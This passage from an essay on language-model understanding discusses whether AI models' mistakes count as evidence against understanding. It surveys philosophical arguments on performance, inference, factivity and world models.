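*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found a related gap after altering sound problems so that they no longer had a valid answer. On 14 of 30 altered problems, Claude Sonnet 5 ran the check that reveals the flaw and still reached the wrong conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the cases it got wrong, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for a situation that couldn't exist, such as the bending left in a structure by a load that would have made it collapse. These failures show that models can still have information without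 using it, but the evidence doesn't show how often this happens in the newest models.

### The case for discounting mistakes

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that language models have beliefs, plans and understanding. They use the term *Performance–Existence Fallacy* for the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks mental capacities. Children cry over something an imaginary friend said, and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who conclude that humans are mindless because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

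The book also discusses some of the most embarrassing failures. When the philosophers asked ChatGPT for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it described a man who had done so at low tide. But it said no when they asked whether such a crossing was possible. An early model solved 1% of a set of puzzles about stacking coloured blocks, while people solved 78%. Another puzzle asks how a farmer can take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat with room for only one of them. ChatGPT gave the standard long solution even when the puzzle was changed so that the boat could hold all three.

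Cappelen and Dever agree that a system may need some minimum success rate to have an ability, but they think the minimum must be low enough for an eight-year-old to meet. They add that the success rate depends on the tasks. An eight-year-old will beat a language model at some planning tasks and lose at others. A critic who says that language models fail too often to have an ability has to explain why the tasks the child does better at should decide the matter.

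A critic could also point to how strange some of the answers are. Someone who says that the capital of Missouri is St Louis has made an ordinary mistake, but if they answer "only on Tuesdays", we may doubt that they understood the question, until we learn that they thought we had asked about a yoga class. Cappelen and Dever look for similar explanations of ChatGPT's errors. The question about the Channel implies that someone has walked across, so a system with a strong tendency to give the answer it is asked for will produce nonsense. When Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT to read the farmer puzzle carefully and not to assume it was familiar, it put everything in the boat.

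Errors on easy tasks are the hardest to excuse. A wrong answer to 3477 + 2508 hardly affects our view of whether someone can add, but a wrong answer to 1 + 1 does. Cappelen and Dever reply that what is easy for us may not be easy for a language model. People see a hollow mask as a protruding face because human vision developed among faces that protrude, but we don't conclude that they can't see. Language models developed under different conditions, so they may make errors where we don't expect them.

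These replies weaken many arguments from particular mistakes, but they don't show that poor performance is never evidence that a system doesn't understand. Cappelen and Dever accept that a system can go "too wrong", and that a runner who never runs a mile in under ten minutes isn't of Olympic standard. Their explanations also need testing in the ways the previous section described. The hint about the farmer puzzle is a good test because it doesn't supply the answer. If their explanation of the Channel story is right, ChatGPT should invent fewer things when questions contain no false assumptions.

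### Is a faulty inference still an inference?

The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang make a related argument that language models don't think. They hold that a thinker must be rational, in the sense that most of its inferences are correct. They argue that a language model's inferences would be mostly incorrect, because its evidence would be about patterns of words while its conclusions would be about the world.

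In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject the claim that thinking requires rationality. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. If a system is irrational because it makes incorrect inferences, it is still making inferences, and so it is thinking. They compare this to seeing a straight stick as bent, which is still seeing.

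The argument only helps once we know that a system is making inferences. A random word generator can print a false conclusion without inferring anything. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models don't make inferences either, though they don't claim to have settled the question. They suspect that if the models think at all, they only associate one thought with another, as someone might think of pepper after salt. Even inference needn't involve understanding. The pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger is reasoning from a rule, but she doesn't understand borrowing.

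### What do children and biased adults show?

Cappelen and Dever's comparison with children shows that errors aren't conclusive, but not that they are irrelevant, because we start with much more evidence about children than about machines. Suppose that a certain mistake is four times as likely from someone who lacks an ability as from someone who has it. If we were 99.9% sure that a child had the ability, the mistake would lower our confidence to 99.6%. If we were 50% sure that a machine had it, the same mistake would lower our confidence to 20%. The mistake is equally strong evidence in both cases, and we can dismiss the child's only because we were already almost sure that the child had the ability.

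The comparison also conflates having a mind with understanding a particular thing. A child's errors don't show that she has no mind, but psychologists use them to find out what she understands. In a standard test, a child sees someone put an object in one place and leave. The object is then moved while the person is away. If the child expects the person to look in the new place, psychologists take this as evidence that she doesn't yet understand that people can have false beliefs. Similarly, a gambler who thinks a coin is due to land heads after five tails has beliefs and desires, but misunderstands chance.

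Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue in *Understanding Large Language Models* that sceptics are wrong to treat cognition as all or nothing. One of their examples is a 2023 study by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who changed a test of false beliefs so that a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" was transparent. GPT-3.5 often answered as if a person looking at the bag would not see the popcorn, and Ullman concluded that language models probably have no grasp of other minds. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated what people could see. The models seem to have struggled mainly with what "transparent" implies, rather than with beliefs.

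Keller and Eisenmann say that if cognitive abilities were all or nothing, any significant gap between humans and models would prove that the models lacked the ability. This concedes too much to the sceptics, since a system with such an ability could still slip, or fail because of an obstacle such as a confusing question. If understanding does come in degrees, mistakes are still evidence, but they may show that a system has less understanding rather than none.

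### Does understanding have to be true?

Suppose we look inside a system and find that its world model is false in places. If understanding requires truth, that alone might show that the system does not understand.

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding is *factive*, which means that we understand something only if what we believe about it is true. His example is a reader who can correctly answer questions about why the Comanche people once dominated the southern plains of North America. If the answers were false, the reader would not understand that history, even if they formed a coherent story. On this view, believing Ptolemy's astronomy does not give someone an understanding of the planets, even if they understand what the theory claims.

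Catherine Elgin disagrees, because much of what we call understanding contains falsehoods. A child who learns that humans descended from apes has some understanding of evolution, even if our distant ancestors were not quite what we now call apes. Copernicus understood the Earth's motion better than his predecessors, although he thought its orbit was made up of circles. Elgin also argues that idealisations, such as the ideal gas law, can help scientists understand something by leaving out distractions. According to Chen and colleagues, defenders of the truth requirement reply that the understanding in such cases doesn't come from the inaccurate part.

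On a middle view, only the central claims must be true. Kvanvig himself allowed some peripheral falsehoods, and Moti Mizrahi defended a version of this view for scientific idealisations in 2012. Elgin objects that idealisations are often central to a theory. The derivation of the ideal gas law, for example, depends on idealised assumptions about molecules.

These positions give different verdicts on a predictor that errs because its model is wrong.

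- If everything in the model must be true, EQUATION doesn't understand how real objects fall, because it treats them as if there were no air. It might still understand falling in a vacuum. By this standard, almost no learned model of a complicated subject would provide understanding, and few people would have it either.
- On the middle view, EQUATION's central claim is that distance grows with the square of the time. For a dropped stone, air resistance is peripheral, so EQUATION can understand how the stone falls. For a feather, air resistance is central, and EQUATION doesn't understand how it falls. Similarly, a chess program that has omitted *en passant* is wrong about something peripheral, while one whose rooks can pass through pawns is wrong about something central.
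- On Elgin's view, ignoring the air can contribute to understanding because it brings out the effect of gravity. But this excuses only falsehoods that do some such work. An invented birthday, or a pawn on the wrong square, doesn't help anyone see how anything works.

All of these verdicts concern what a system's model contains, so a slip counts against none of them.

### Can an accurate model fall short of understanding?

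Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system could have a perfectly accurate world model and still not understand. They dispute the idea that tracking states and how they change is enough for understanding, but they don't deny that AI systems can understand things.

Gupta and Pruthi use an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone sets up a row of 641 dominoes and tips the first. If the number has a divisor, one stretch of dominoes falls, and if it has none, another stretch falls. A model of every domino would make no prediction errors. We could use it to trace why a certain domino in the first stretch stays standing, and would find that its neighbours never fell, and so on back through the whole network. But Gupta and Pruthi think the explanation is that 641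 is prime, which isn't a fact about any domino.

They make the same point about mathematical proofs. Someone can check that every line of a proof follows from earlier ones without seeing which step is the key idea or why anyone would try it. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds 1. A reader can verify this step and still find it arbitrary. Their last example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Following Karl Popper, they argue that understanding the theory requires knowing the problem it was meant to solve, which was to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

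An obvious reply is to add "641 is prime" to the states in the world model. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, no failure of understanding could count against the theory that understanding is having a world model.

Gupta and Pruthi submitted their paper to an AI conference, and the reviews are public. Several reviewers complained that the paper never defines understanding, and some that it has no experiments. One called the argument circular because the paper defines world models narrowly and then finds that they leave things out. The same reviewer asked why a state for primality would make the theory untestable. Gupta and Pruthi replied that understanding is so disputed that any definition would give false precision, and that unlimited freedom to choose the states makes the theory too vague to test. The conference accepted the paper as a poster, and the official who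 recommended this noted that none of the reviewers was a philosopher.

The reviewer's question about primality is a good one. Researchers could test whether a network represents primality with the same kinds of probes and edits that they used on Othello-GPT's representation of the board. They could also check whether the network uses the same internal state for dominoes and for a machine made of water pipes. The theory risks becoming untestable only if people add states after each failure without testing for them.

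Gupta and Pruthi are still right that correct predictions about dominoes don't establish that a system has grasped why they fall as they do. An ability-based account can accept this by widening the test. The perfect domino simulator makes no mistakes about which dominoes will fall, but it can't answer what 641 and 643 have in common (both are prime). Its error rate is therefore zero only if the test leaves out that question.

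### Which mistakes matter on each account?

The same mistake can be important on one account and minor on the other.

| Mistake | On a model-based account | On an ability-based account |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated slip on a familiar kind of task | Weak evidence, since the right structure may be there | A small loss of reliability, unless the answer is ridiculous |
| Failure whenever cases differ from the training data | Strong evidence that the structure behind the right answers is missing | The ability doesn't extend to those cases |
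| A correct definition followed by wrong applications | The information may be absent, or present and unused, so we need to look inside | The system can define the concept but can't reliably use it |
| A small error due to a useful simplification | Little evidence against understanding if the central relation is right | A loss only if the task needs more precision |
| An invented answer about an arbitrary fact | Hardly any evidence about how well the system models the subject | A failure to recognise what it can't answer, if that is part of the ability |

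Chen and colleagues cite the taxi experiment described earlier as a challenge to the claim that a network had model-based understanding, because its routes implied impossible streets. But Beckmann and colleagues later found an accurate map in the network trained on random walks, so on a model-based account it can count as understanding Manhattan's streets despite its errors. On an ability-based account, the answer depends on whether the relevant ability includes handling trips with many detours. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most when an AI system is used as a tool, while its internal model may matter more to people who want to learn from it. A taxi company would need the network to handle detours, but someone extracting a street map from it might not mind its routing errors.
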